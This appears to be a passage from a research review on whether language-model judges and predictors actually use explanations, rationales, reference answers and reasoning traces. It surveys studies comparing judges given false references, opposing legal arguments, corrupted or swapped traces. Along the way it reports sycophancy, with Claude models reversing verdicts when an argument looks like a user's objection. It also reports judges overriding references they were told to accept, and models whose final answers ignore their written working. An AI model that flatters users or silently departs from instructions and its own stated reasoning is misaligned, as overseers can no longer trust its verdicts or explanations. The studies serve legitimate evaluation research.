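In a test with re-paired rationales, a result like this would suggest that the judge made little use of whether the reasons fitted the case. It does not suggest that here, because the substitute concerns the same case and defends the same answer. In the housing example, the substitute would be an explanation from a second office that also refused the family, and it may well cite the same assets and the same limit. A predictor that read every word would do almost as well with it as with the original, and so would one that picked up only a confident defence of the refusal. The swap tests whether it matters whose reasons the predictor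 is given, but not whether the predictor needs reasons about this case at all.

The second possibility deserves attention because the predictors expected answers to change too often. When a model's answer stayed the same on the new case, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. If the model kept its original answer on about 65% of the new cases, that drop alone would account for this predictor's gain of 11.9 points. A paragraph that merely made the original answer look well founded might have the same effect.

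However, explanations don't always make predictors repeat the first answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study by the same two Vienna researchers, language models predicted yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. They usually repeated GPT-4's original answer less often when they saw its explanations. The reduction was largest when language models had written the follow-up questions and GPT-4's original answer had been wrong. In those cases, the stronger of the two predictors repeated that answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

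Mayne and colleagues also describe one case in which the particular reasons clearly mattered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the new case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the explanation from the model they were predicting and wrong when given the other model's. The original case and answer were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to a general benefit from having an explanation or a tendency to repeat the first answer. However, the researchers picked this example as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

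The tester could separate these possibilities on a larger scale by giving the predictor an explanation written for another employee whom the same model also expected to leave. If most of the gain remained, the predictors would mainly be responding to the presence of a defence, but if it disappeared, they would need reasons specific to the case.

### When explanations make predictions worse

An explanation can't mislead a predictor that ignores it, so misleading explanations are useful evidence about whether predictors read them. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after seeing it. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B among the ten models for which they list it.

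In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. All five predictors had forecast that it would continue straight, as its stated principle implied.

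One would expect this mistake from predictors that relied on the explanation, but a predictor that repeated GPT-5.2's first answer would also have made it. A case can also be labeled "highly misleading" even if the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

Losses relative to the runs without explanations are better evidence. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of −30.4% (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%), meaning the predictors did worse with them than without them. The text must have changed some of the predictors' answers, although it may have just made them repeat the original answer too often.

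In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found losses that depended on the strength of the predictor. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The predictor read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

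At first, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on thousands of reports from their experiments, so that the models would name causes and the edits that would reveal those causes. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but lowered the scores of the stronger ones. The researchers attribute the lower scores to confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

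The simple model from the earlier discussion of scoring shows how one set of explanations can have both effects. As before, the text settles the predictor's answer with probability r, and the prior is right with probability p. Because the explanation now concerns a different case, it points to the correct answer only with some probability q. Then:

- accuracy with the explanation = rq + (1 − r)p
- gain = r(q − p)

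Suppose the text settles half of a predictor's answers, and those answers are right 70% of the time (q = 0.7). The text raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for a weak predictor whose prior is right 60% of the time and lowers it by 5 for a strong one whose prior is right 80% of the time, even though it influences both equally often. If the prior is right 70% of the time, accuracy doesn't change, no matter how many answers the text settles.

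Karvonen and colleagues found a similar null result in a separate experiment. They gave predictors the output of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as lists of active features. None of the tools improved predictions overall. The outputs did change the predictors' answers, but the helpful changes were offset by cases in which the output was misleading or lacked the relevant information.

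### Random sentences and fluent rewrites

Hong and Roth included a control that comes closer to a substitution test. GPT-5-mini predicted Llama-3-8B's answer to a second question about a Wikipedia passage. Its exact-match accuracy rose by 16.9 points when it was shown, in a fixed template, the sentence that had most influenced Llama-3-8B's first answer. The average gain was 4.5 points when the same template contained randomly chosen sentences.

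The template was identical in both conditions, so about three quarters of the gain depended on which sentence it contained. This is good evidence that the predictor used the content of the explanation. It is less clear whether the predictor learned anything from that content about how Llama reasons. The predictor prompts that Hong and Roth print include the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may simply supply facts the predictor needs for the second question.

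One of their examples supports the same conclusion. Without the model's reasoning, the predictor predicted that the model would answer "1890" to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With that reasoning, the predictor correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The reasoning gave the predictor information about the passage that any accurate summary could also have provided.

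Fluent rewriting may lose detail, as an example about steam engines shows. The template quoted a whole sentence, which said that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. GPT-4o-mini's smoother version kept the patent and its date but dropped the invention. A predictor could answer a question about 1804 from the first version but not from the second. For Llama, rewriting cut the gain from 16.9 points to 1.7.

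The size of these effects depends heavily on the predictor. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the gain from quoting the influential sentence shrank to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. They report the random-sentence control only for Llama's explanations and not with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, so its clear result may not hold for other predictors.

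### Why some studies find large gains and others almost none

Poché and colleagues found that explanations raised predictors' accuracy by at most a few points, while Mayne and colleagues found gains of 4 to 11 points before normalisation. The predictors had similar room to improve, because their accuracy without explanations averaged roughly two thirds in the first study and 64% to 75% in the second. Since p in the formula was about the same, the difference in gains must come from how often the explanation determined the answer (r) or how often it indicated the correct one (q).

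Much of the difference probably comes from what the predictors had to predict. In Mayne's experiments, the explanation concerned a case almost identical to the new one. If a model's explanation attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, that helps predict its verdict on the same patient ten years younger. In Poché's experiments, the explanations covered classes in general or twenty other texts, and half the test cases were the classifier's mistakes. Knowing why the classifier labelled one biography "surgeon" may not help much in understanding why it mislabelled another. Mayne and colleagues' results support this account, since the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B shrank as they let the new case differ from the original in more features.

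Familiarity with the task also matters. A film review usually contains enough evidence to settle its sentiment, so a predictor can reach a firm answer and keep it. A short medical profile often leaves the diagnosis open, and the model's answer depends on how it weighs details such as the patient's age and a normal cholesterol reading against each other. The predictor's own answer is then a less reliable guide to the model's, and an explanation that reveals the model's weighting can add more. The exception among Poché's datasets, which contains easily confused emotions, fits this pattern.

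Mayne's models explained their own answers, whereas the written rationales in Poché's study came from a language model that had no part in the classifier's decisions. That model could justify a label but had no special access to the classifier's reasons for it.

Predictor strength is harder to assess, because a strong predictor can extract more from an explanation but needs it less. The five predictors in Mayne's study show the second effect:

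| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The last column uses r = 0.49 and q = 0.89 for every predictor, values chosen to fit the data. The close match shows that the stronger predictors' smaller gains can be explained without assuming that they read less. They had better priors, so the explanations corrected fewer mistakes. The match doesn't prove that the text determined half of every predictor's answers, since other models could fit five points equally well.

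The Vienna study of yes-or-no questions found the same pattern with two predictors. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of the gain may have come from the predictors answering more often, because they could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

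Twenty-eight people did the same task on a smaller set of questions. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale of one to five. Some had clearly read the explanations and been misled by them. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

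## Experiments in which the text argues against the judge's own answer

If the rationale and the judge's prior both point to "not allowed", that answer could have come from either. When they conflict, as when the housing file points to refusal and the explanation argues for admission, the answer shows which one the judge followed. This is why the formula for r needs opposite rationales, and why misleading explanations were such useful evidence in Mayne's experiments.

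If the judge gives the answer the text argues for instead of its own, the text must have influenced it. But if the judge keeps its own answer, it may have ignored the text or read it and rejected it as wrong. An auditor would distrust a judge that ignores explanations but might value one that rejects bad ones.

### Marking answers against a false reference

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to mark answers. The judge gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reference is false.

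The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth, then replaced the reference answers in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. One such swap changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

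GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. Each judge marked both candidates against each reference. A candidate counts as correct if it matches the reference in the prompt, even if the candidate and reference are both false, so the task is easy for anyone who follows the instructions.

The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of them lost when the reference was false. SciQ contains science questions and NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions.

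| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | NQ-Open, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

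Llama-3.3-70B was right only 36.2% of the time on science questions with random swaps, worse than a coin toss. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues write that all the judges' scores dropped substantially. Larger models were not reliably better, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary one.

In another condition, Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could do the task when the reference matched their own answer. The losses were also larger when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, and smaller on questions whose answers change quickly. These results suggest that the judges' own knowledge interfered with their use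 of the reference.

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies, all on GPT-4o. Telling the model to rely solely on the reference cut the loss on science questions with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples made almost no difference on those questions. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with random swaps but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned answers gave losses of 65.4 points with random swaps and 11.8 with plausible ones.

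A reference answer is a bare statement such as "126", with no rationale, and the prompt tells the judge to treat it as correct. The study shows how often a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of a reference answer it was told to accept, but not how the same judge would treat an argument.

### Judges that noticed the reference and overrode it

The four pairings of reference and candidate are more informative than the accuracy scores. A judge that ignored the reference would accept true answers and reject false ones, whichever reference was in the prompt. The next table shows the percentage of candidates that each judge accepted on science questions with random swaps. In the last column, the false answer matches the false reference.

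| Judge | True answer, true reference | True answer, false reference | False answer, true reference | False answer, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge that follows the reference | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ideal judge that ignores the reference | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.4 | 76.9 | 14.5 | 47.1 |
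| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 99.9 | 76.0 | 3.3 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o used the reference, because its acceptance of true answers fell from 96.3% to 14.5% when the reference was false. But it also rejected 86% of the false answers that matched the false reference, as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B usually accepted an answer that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference, but its acceptance of false answers still rose by about 33 percentage points when the reference supported them.

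GPT-4o also gave more weight to believable references. It accepted only 1% of the plausible false answers when given a true reference, but 60.5% when given a matching false one. The false reference raised acceptance by about 60 points for plausible false answers and about 12 for random ones, so GPT-4o must have read it.

GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference openly. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that it marked correctly at first but incorrectly when asked to reason step by step. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to override the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate gave the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the candidate wrong.

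### Opposing advocates before a model judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how judge models respond to real arguments in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in these cases had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either side. Four language models acting as advocates wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, then decided the case as a court in the case's jurisdiction would.

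The researchers tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would pick each advocate about 50% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63% and 91% of the time.

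Part of this effect came from the content of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against another version of itself that was also given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one difference was statistically significant by itself. The judges' preferences did not closely match those of human experts. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them, and neither rated GPT-4o the weakest.

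The order of the parties had a large effect. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Three judges consistently favoured the party that came first, and five favoured the party that came second. Some of the other reversals must be random variation, since GPT-5-nano gave its more common answer only 72% of the time even with no arguments to read.

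The number of arguments mattered less. The advocate who made more separate points won more often with 15 of the 20 judges, but that advocate's win rate ranged only from 43% to 59% across all the judges. Eight judges showed a significant preference, five for more points and three for fewer. Counting points is also unreliable. Two human annotators agreed on the count in only one of 50 texts, and the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count the rest.

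The gap between strong and weak advocates was larger in American cases than in Irish ones for 34 of 40 combinations of judge and set-up, and language models probably know much more American law. The difference between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40. Suttle and Lillis read this pattern as a sign that the legal substance of the arguments, and not just rhetorical skill, helps to persuade the judges. More legal knowledge did not make the judges less responsive to the advocates, whereas on the science questions their knowledge made them resist the text.

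### One argument for the opposite verdict

Suttle and Lillis also tested opposing arguments directly. A judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the party it had ruled against. In one version, the argument came in a new prompt that did not mention the earlier decision. In the other, the argument followed the earlier decision as a reply from the user.

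The table shows how often some of the judges changed their decisions. The last column shows how often each judge gave its more common answer to a case when given no arguments.

| Judge | Switched, new prompt | Switched, after its own decision | More common answer with no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% | 97% |
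| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 93% | 69% | 94% |

These follow rates range from almost never to almost always. Gemini's 7% may include no persuasion, because a judge that gives its usual answer 92% of the time will change its answer on 8% to 15% of repeated runs. Qwen3-32B was just as steady without arguments, so nearly all of its switches must be due to the argument.

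A judge with a low follow rate may still have read the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 11% of cases when the argument came in a new prompt. But when both sides had an advocate, it sided with GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o about 73% of the time, which it could not have done if it had ignored what they wrote. It apparently read the lone opposing argument too and usually judged it insufficient, although this comparison can't show what happened in any particular case.

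A high follow rate does not prove careful reading either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning switched in 82% of cases, but it barely distinguished strong advocates from weak ones, and reversing the order of the parties changed most of its decisions. A judge that reads only which side an argument supports would be expected to behave this way, since it would follow a single argument but have little basis for choosing between two opposing ones.

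The Claude models switched far more often when they saw their own decision first. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. In that version, the argument looks like an objection from the user. A substitution test should therefore put the opposite rationale in a fresh prompt that doesn't include the judge's earlier answer.

Two features of the design limit what it shows about how a model judges another system's verdicts. These cases were close enough to divide appeal judges, so changing sides was often reasonable, whereas the housing rules clearly exclude the family. The judge model was also ruling on the case itself, so it did not have to work out what another system had decided.

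### Labels with no argument behind them

A judge may also respond to text that contains no reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open-weight models which of two summaries was better. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference between them. They then added labels naming the supposed source of each summary, either a language model or an older summarising program. In other variations, they swapped the labels or replaced them with placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information.

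The main score is the share of verdict changes that went towards the label. With the "true" labels, it was 1.00 for all five judges under an ordinary prompt. With placebo labels, it was about 1.00 for three of them, but with swapped labels it was close to zero.

A score of 1.00 means that every verdict that changed moved towards the label, whether two verdicts in 1,000 changed or 400 did. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so these results can't show how strong the effect was.

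Another of their measures does count changed verdicts. The researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then revealed the correct ones, and between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed under the ordinary prompt. This is odd if the swapped labels had hardly changed the verdicts. The correction itself may have prompted the judges to revise, much as the Claude models backed down when someone objected to their decision.

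When the judges had to write down evidence from the texts before scoring them, and could not change that evidence afterwards, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Even when a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, its two explanations were very different. Because a cue can change the explanation without changing the verdict, a tester who looks only at verdicts may miss signs that the judge read the text.

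### Unread or overruled

Suppose a judge receives the opposite rationale for the housing family, and that rationale leaves out the assets. If the judge still answers "not allowed", it may have ignored the rationale, or it may have detected the omission and rejected the argument.

How to interpret that answer depends on the wording of the question. "Should this family be admitted?" calls for the judge's own ruling, so a judge that spots the flaw is right to answer "not allowed". If the question is "Which verdict did the author of this explanation reach?", the only correct answer is "allowed", however bad the argument is. A recovery test is meant to find out what another system decided, so the tester should ask about the author. A tester who asks for the judge's own ruling instead will record good rulings as failures to read.

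Asking both questions in separate prompts is more useful than asking either alone. Judge A, from the earlier example, kept the original verdict on 168 of 200 cases with opposite rationales. Suppose it correctly identifies the author's verdict on 195 of the same 200. Then it can't have kept the original verdicts because it failed to understand the texts. If it correctly identifies the author's verdict on only 90, its prior is affecting its answers even when the question is about what the text says.

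One weakness of the author question is that a judge can answer it from the words "therefore succeeds" without following the argument. Another is that the judge may read a text when asked about it, even if it would have skipped that text when ruling on the case.

In Lee's experiment, a similar instruction told the judge to rely solely on the reference and set its own opinion aside. It reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on science questions by 14.6 points when the swaps were random, but by less than two points when they were plausible. A tester therefore can't assume that a clear instruction will keep the judge's own opinion out of its answer.

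### Hiding the case

When a judge reads the opposite rationale without the file, it can't base its answer on the file, so if it answers "allowed", the text is clear enough to convey its verdict. If the judge returns to "not allowed" when the file is included, something in the file or the rules outweighed the text.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, used a version of this method on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers wrote the start of the working and included an arithmetic mistake. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted working included the mistake 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from there to a total of $20. After finishing its working, it gave the correct answer of $18 without mentioning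 the mistake.

The model might have ignored its working and solved the problem again. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question in one condition and made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The table shows how often, on school mathematics problems, the final answer was right although the working ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Question hidden | Forced opening |
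|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not merely ignore the faulty working. The condition with the question hidden supports this, because the model must have taken the 16, 3 and 4 from the working, its only source for them, and then rejected the sum. But the working repeated most of the facts in the question, so the model could still have used those numbers to solve the problem from scratch. When the question was visible, it could have taken the numbers from the question instead.

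The forced opening is weaker evidence, because a model can write that its answer relies on the working without relying on it. In the researchers' example, the model wrote the required words and then redid the calculation from the beginning. The opening probably had some effect, though, since R1-8B corrected the mistake much less often with it.

These models were also trying to solve a problem, and the text they read looked like their own working. A judge reading someone else's reasons may be more or less sceptical. Anyone running a substitution test should check what the rationale reveals before hiding the file. The opposite rationale for the housing family passes this check because it never mentions the assets or the home, so a judge without the file has no facts with which to overrule it.

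### Asking the judge to set out the opposing reasons

A judge that has read a text should be able to summarise it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, used this idea to study judges that check factual claims against evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Xu looked at 150 claims whose correct label in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, is "conflicting". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence is that healthy people are safe, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

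Four recent models still chose "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of these claims. The models may have missed one side of the evidence, or detected both sides and picked one.

In a new conversation, Xu asked each model again whether the evidence contained important support and important refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in the evidence for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had earlier picked one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, they reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. Xu set aside the results for the other two models, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, because they often failed to report a conflict even on claims they had labelled as conflicting.

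The two models could therefore find the opposing evidence when asked, but Xu acknowledges that this doesn't show they had considered it when they gave their verdicts.

Another experiment comes closer to showing the judge text that argues against its own answer. Each model first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with its list in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled one way on 27 of the conflicting claims, and on 18 of those its list included evidence against the ruling. The same was true of 23 of 33 rulings for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. In these cases, the judge had typically listed two items against its ruling.

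In these cases, the judge did notice the other side, but it is less clear that it was wrong to rule against it. The labels come from the dataset, and when two people reviewed 20 of the claims, there was no claim on which both thought the conflict should stand. A judge that lists two weak objections and dismisses them may be right to do so. The evidence also included facts pointing both ways, whereas an opposite rationale is a single argument for one verdict.

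Listing the evidence first also changed the verdicts. The share of conflicting claims on which GPT-5.6 Terra picked one side fell by 11 percentage points, but the model also reported conflict in more of the one-sided claims, and its error rate on those rose from 9% to 20%. Asking for a summary before the ruling therefore somewhat changes the behavior being tested. Asking afterwards, or in a new conversation, doesn't affect the ruling but gives weaker evidence about how the judge reached it.

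The wording of the verdict prompt made an even larger difference. Xu's standard prompt defined "conflicting" in detail, gave three examples of it and told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to one side. With a shorter prompt that only named and briefly described the four labels, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 63% of the conflicting claims instead of 29%. All four models picked a side more often with the shorter prompt, by 15 to 38 percentage points.

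### Comparing confidence

Xu's results suggest that a judge that has read and overruled an argument is barely less sure of its verdict. A panel of three older models reported an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim, and 0.93 when it correctly picked a side on a one-sided claim. The difference was statistically significant but too small to tell individual cases apart. On the claim about face masks, the panel's confidence was 0.96.

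The probabilities of the verdict words were no more informative. In 279 answers from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.9999. The model wrote its reasoning first, and that reasoning had already determined the verdict.

A more promising test for a judge that answers without reasoning first is to keep the case fixed and measure how far a rationale for the opposite verdict shifts the probability of the judge's verdict. A clear shift shows that the text had some effect. If the probability doesn't move, the test can't show whether the judge ignored the text or found it worthless.

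### What an opposite rationale proves

The two questions about the housing family, one about the right ruling and one about the author's verdict, give four possible results. The table assumes that the original verdict was "not allowed" and that the opposite rationale supports "allowed".

| Judge's own ruling | Verdict it attributes to the author | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | The judge understood the text's direction, and the text probably changed its ruling |
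| Not allowed | Allowed | The judge can read the text but did not adopt its verdict |
| Not allowed | Not allowed | The judge's prior prevails even when the question is about the text |
| Allowed | Not allowed | The answers are probably noise or a misunderstanding of the prompt |

A single switch can also happen by chance, so the tester has to compare the number of switches with the number that occur when the judge answers again without a rationale. Switching more often than that shows only that the rationale influenced the judge. GPT-5-nano, for example, switched readily in the legal cases but barely distinguished good arguments from poor ones.

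Only the second row of the table could mean either "unread" or "overruled". To tell which, the tester needs some sign that the text affected the judge while it was ruling. A specific rebuttal would be good evidence, such as an explanation that the author overlooked the $130,000 in assets. But a judge that writes only "the assets exceed the limit" could have taken that from the file.

Varying the quality of the opposite rationale gives stronger evidence than any single answer. For cases that could go either way, the tester can write one rationale with an obvious mistake and another with a reasonable argument. A judge that doesn't read the rationales will keep its verdict equally often with both. A judge that rejects the bad argument and often accepts the good one must have read them, and its refusals count in its favour. GPT-4o's treatment of random and plausible references followed this pattern,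 though its instructions had told it to accept both.

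## Experiments with scrambled, corrupted and swapped reasoning traces

In a substitution test, the judge reads reasons written by another system. The experiments below mostly alter a model's own reasoning trace (the working it writes before its answer) or the traces it learns from in training. They usually measure the share of problems the model answers correctly, rather than the share of another system's verdicts it recovers. They therefore test whether a model needs meaningful text to answer correctly, and provide weaker evidence on whether it would follow reasons it did not write.

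### Errors planted while a model is working

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each trace at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways and had the model finish it eight times. The alterations included paraphrases, wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and the openings of traces on unrelated topics. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of its eight answers were right.

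Most of the models recovered almost every time. After a paragraph about slavery interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the paragraph was unrelated to the problem and resumed solving it. However, recovering from the Wikipedia paragraphs lengthened every model's traces, by between 53% and 665% on average.

Paraphrasing was meant to be harmless, but it caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% of the sentences the model wrote after a paraphrase. A change of tone can therefore reduce accuracy more than a false statement does. Adding the word "Wait" after an early alteration raised recovery on the logic problems by 20.5 points when the alteration was an unrelated opening, and by about three points or less for the other kinds of alteration.

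Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, came closer to a judge test, because their 13 models continued from solutions they had not written. The researchers gave each model the first part of a worked solution to a grade-school maths problem and asked it to finish. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | Average accuracy, intact | Average accuracy, altered | Largest loss in any model |
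|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points |
| Changed units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points |

Arithmetic errors harmed small models most. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fall at all. Some of the smaller effects are weak evidence of resistance to bad text, because the false claims appeared beside the correct equation and the paper's example of extra steps already contains the final answer. The results for unit changes may exaggerate the problem, since some questions never specified a unit.

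The individual answers show how each model handled the altered solution, which a score does not. In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 buttons. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so it must have used the altered number. In another, the solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, corrected it to 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large also got the right total, but it only proposed to review the solution for mistakes and never identified the error. Without that remark, its answer would have looked the same as one from a model that ignored the partial solution.

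### Training on traces from other problems

A more drastic experiment breaks the link between problem and reasoning throughout a model's training. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) ran an early version in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained BART-large, an older language model, on 1,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Also training it to write the correct human rationales raised its accuracy from 84.6% by about one point. "Shuffled" rationales (re-paired, in this report's terms) lowered it by 0.6 points. They also lowered accuracy on most of the harder test sets. On one of these, HANS, the model scored slightly higher with shuffled rationales than with correct ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

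This model wrote its label before its rationale, so the rationale could not have influenced that label. Any effect of rationales came from what the model had learned in training.

Later experiments put the trace before the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Each training example included a log of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve the maze, and for some models the researchers swapped the logs between mazes. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did the same with synthetic grade-school maths problems, where a program can check every step of a trace against the problem. Their models trained on problems with up to 15 arithmetic operations.

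| Training data | Mazes | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, exactly 15 | Maths, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Traces from other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Answers only | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Neither model trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace. The maths model still solved 82% of familiar problems, but a model that had never seen a trace did better (bottom row). These two models could solve short problems without any working, and on long ones they scored little more than the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

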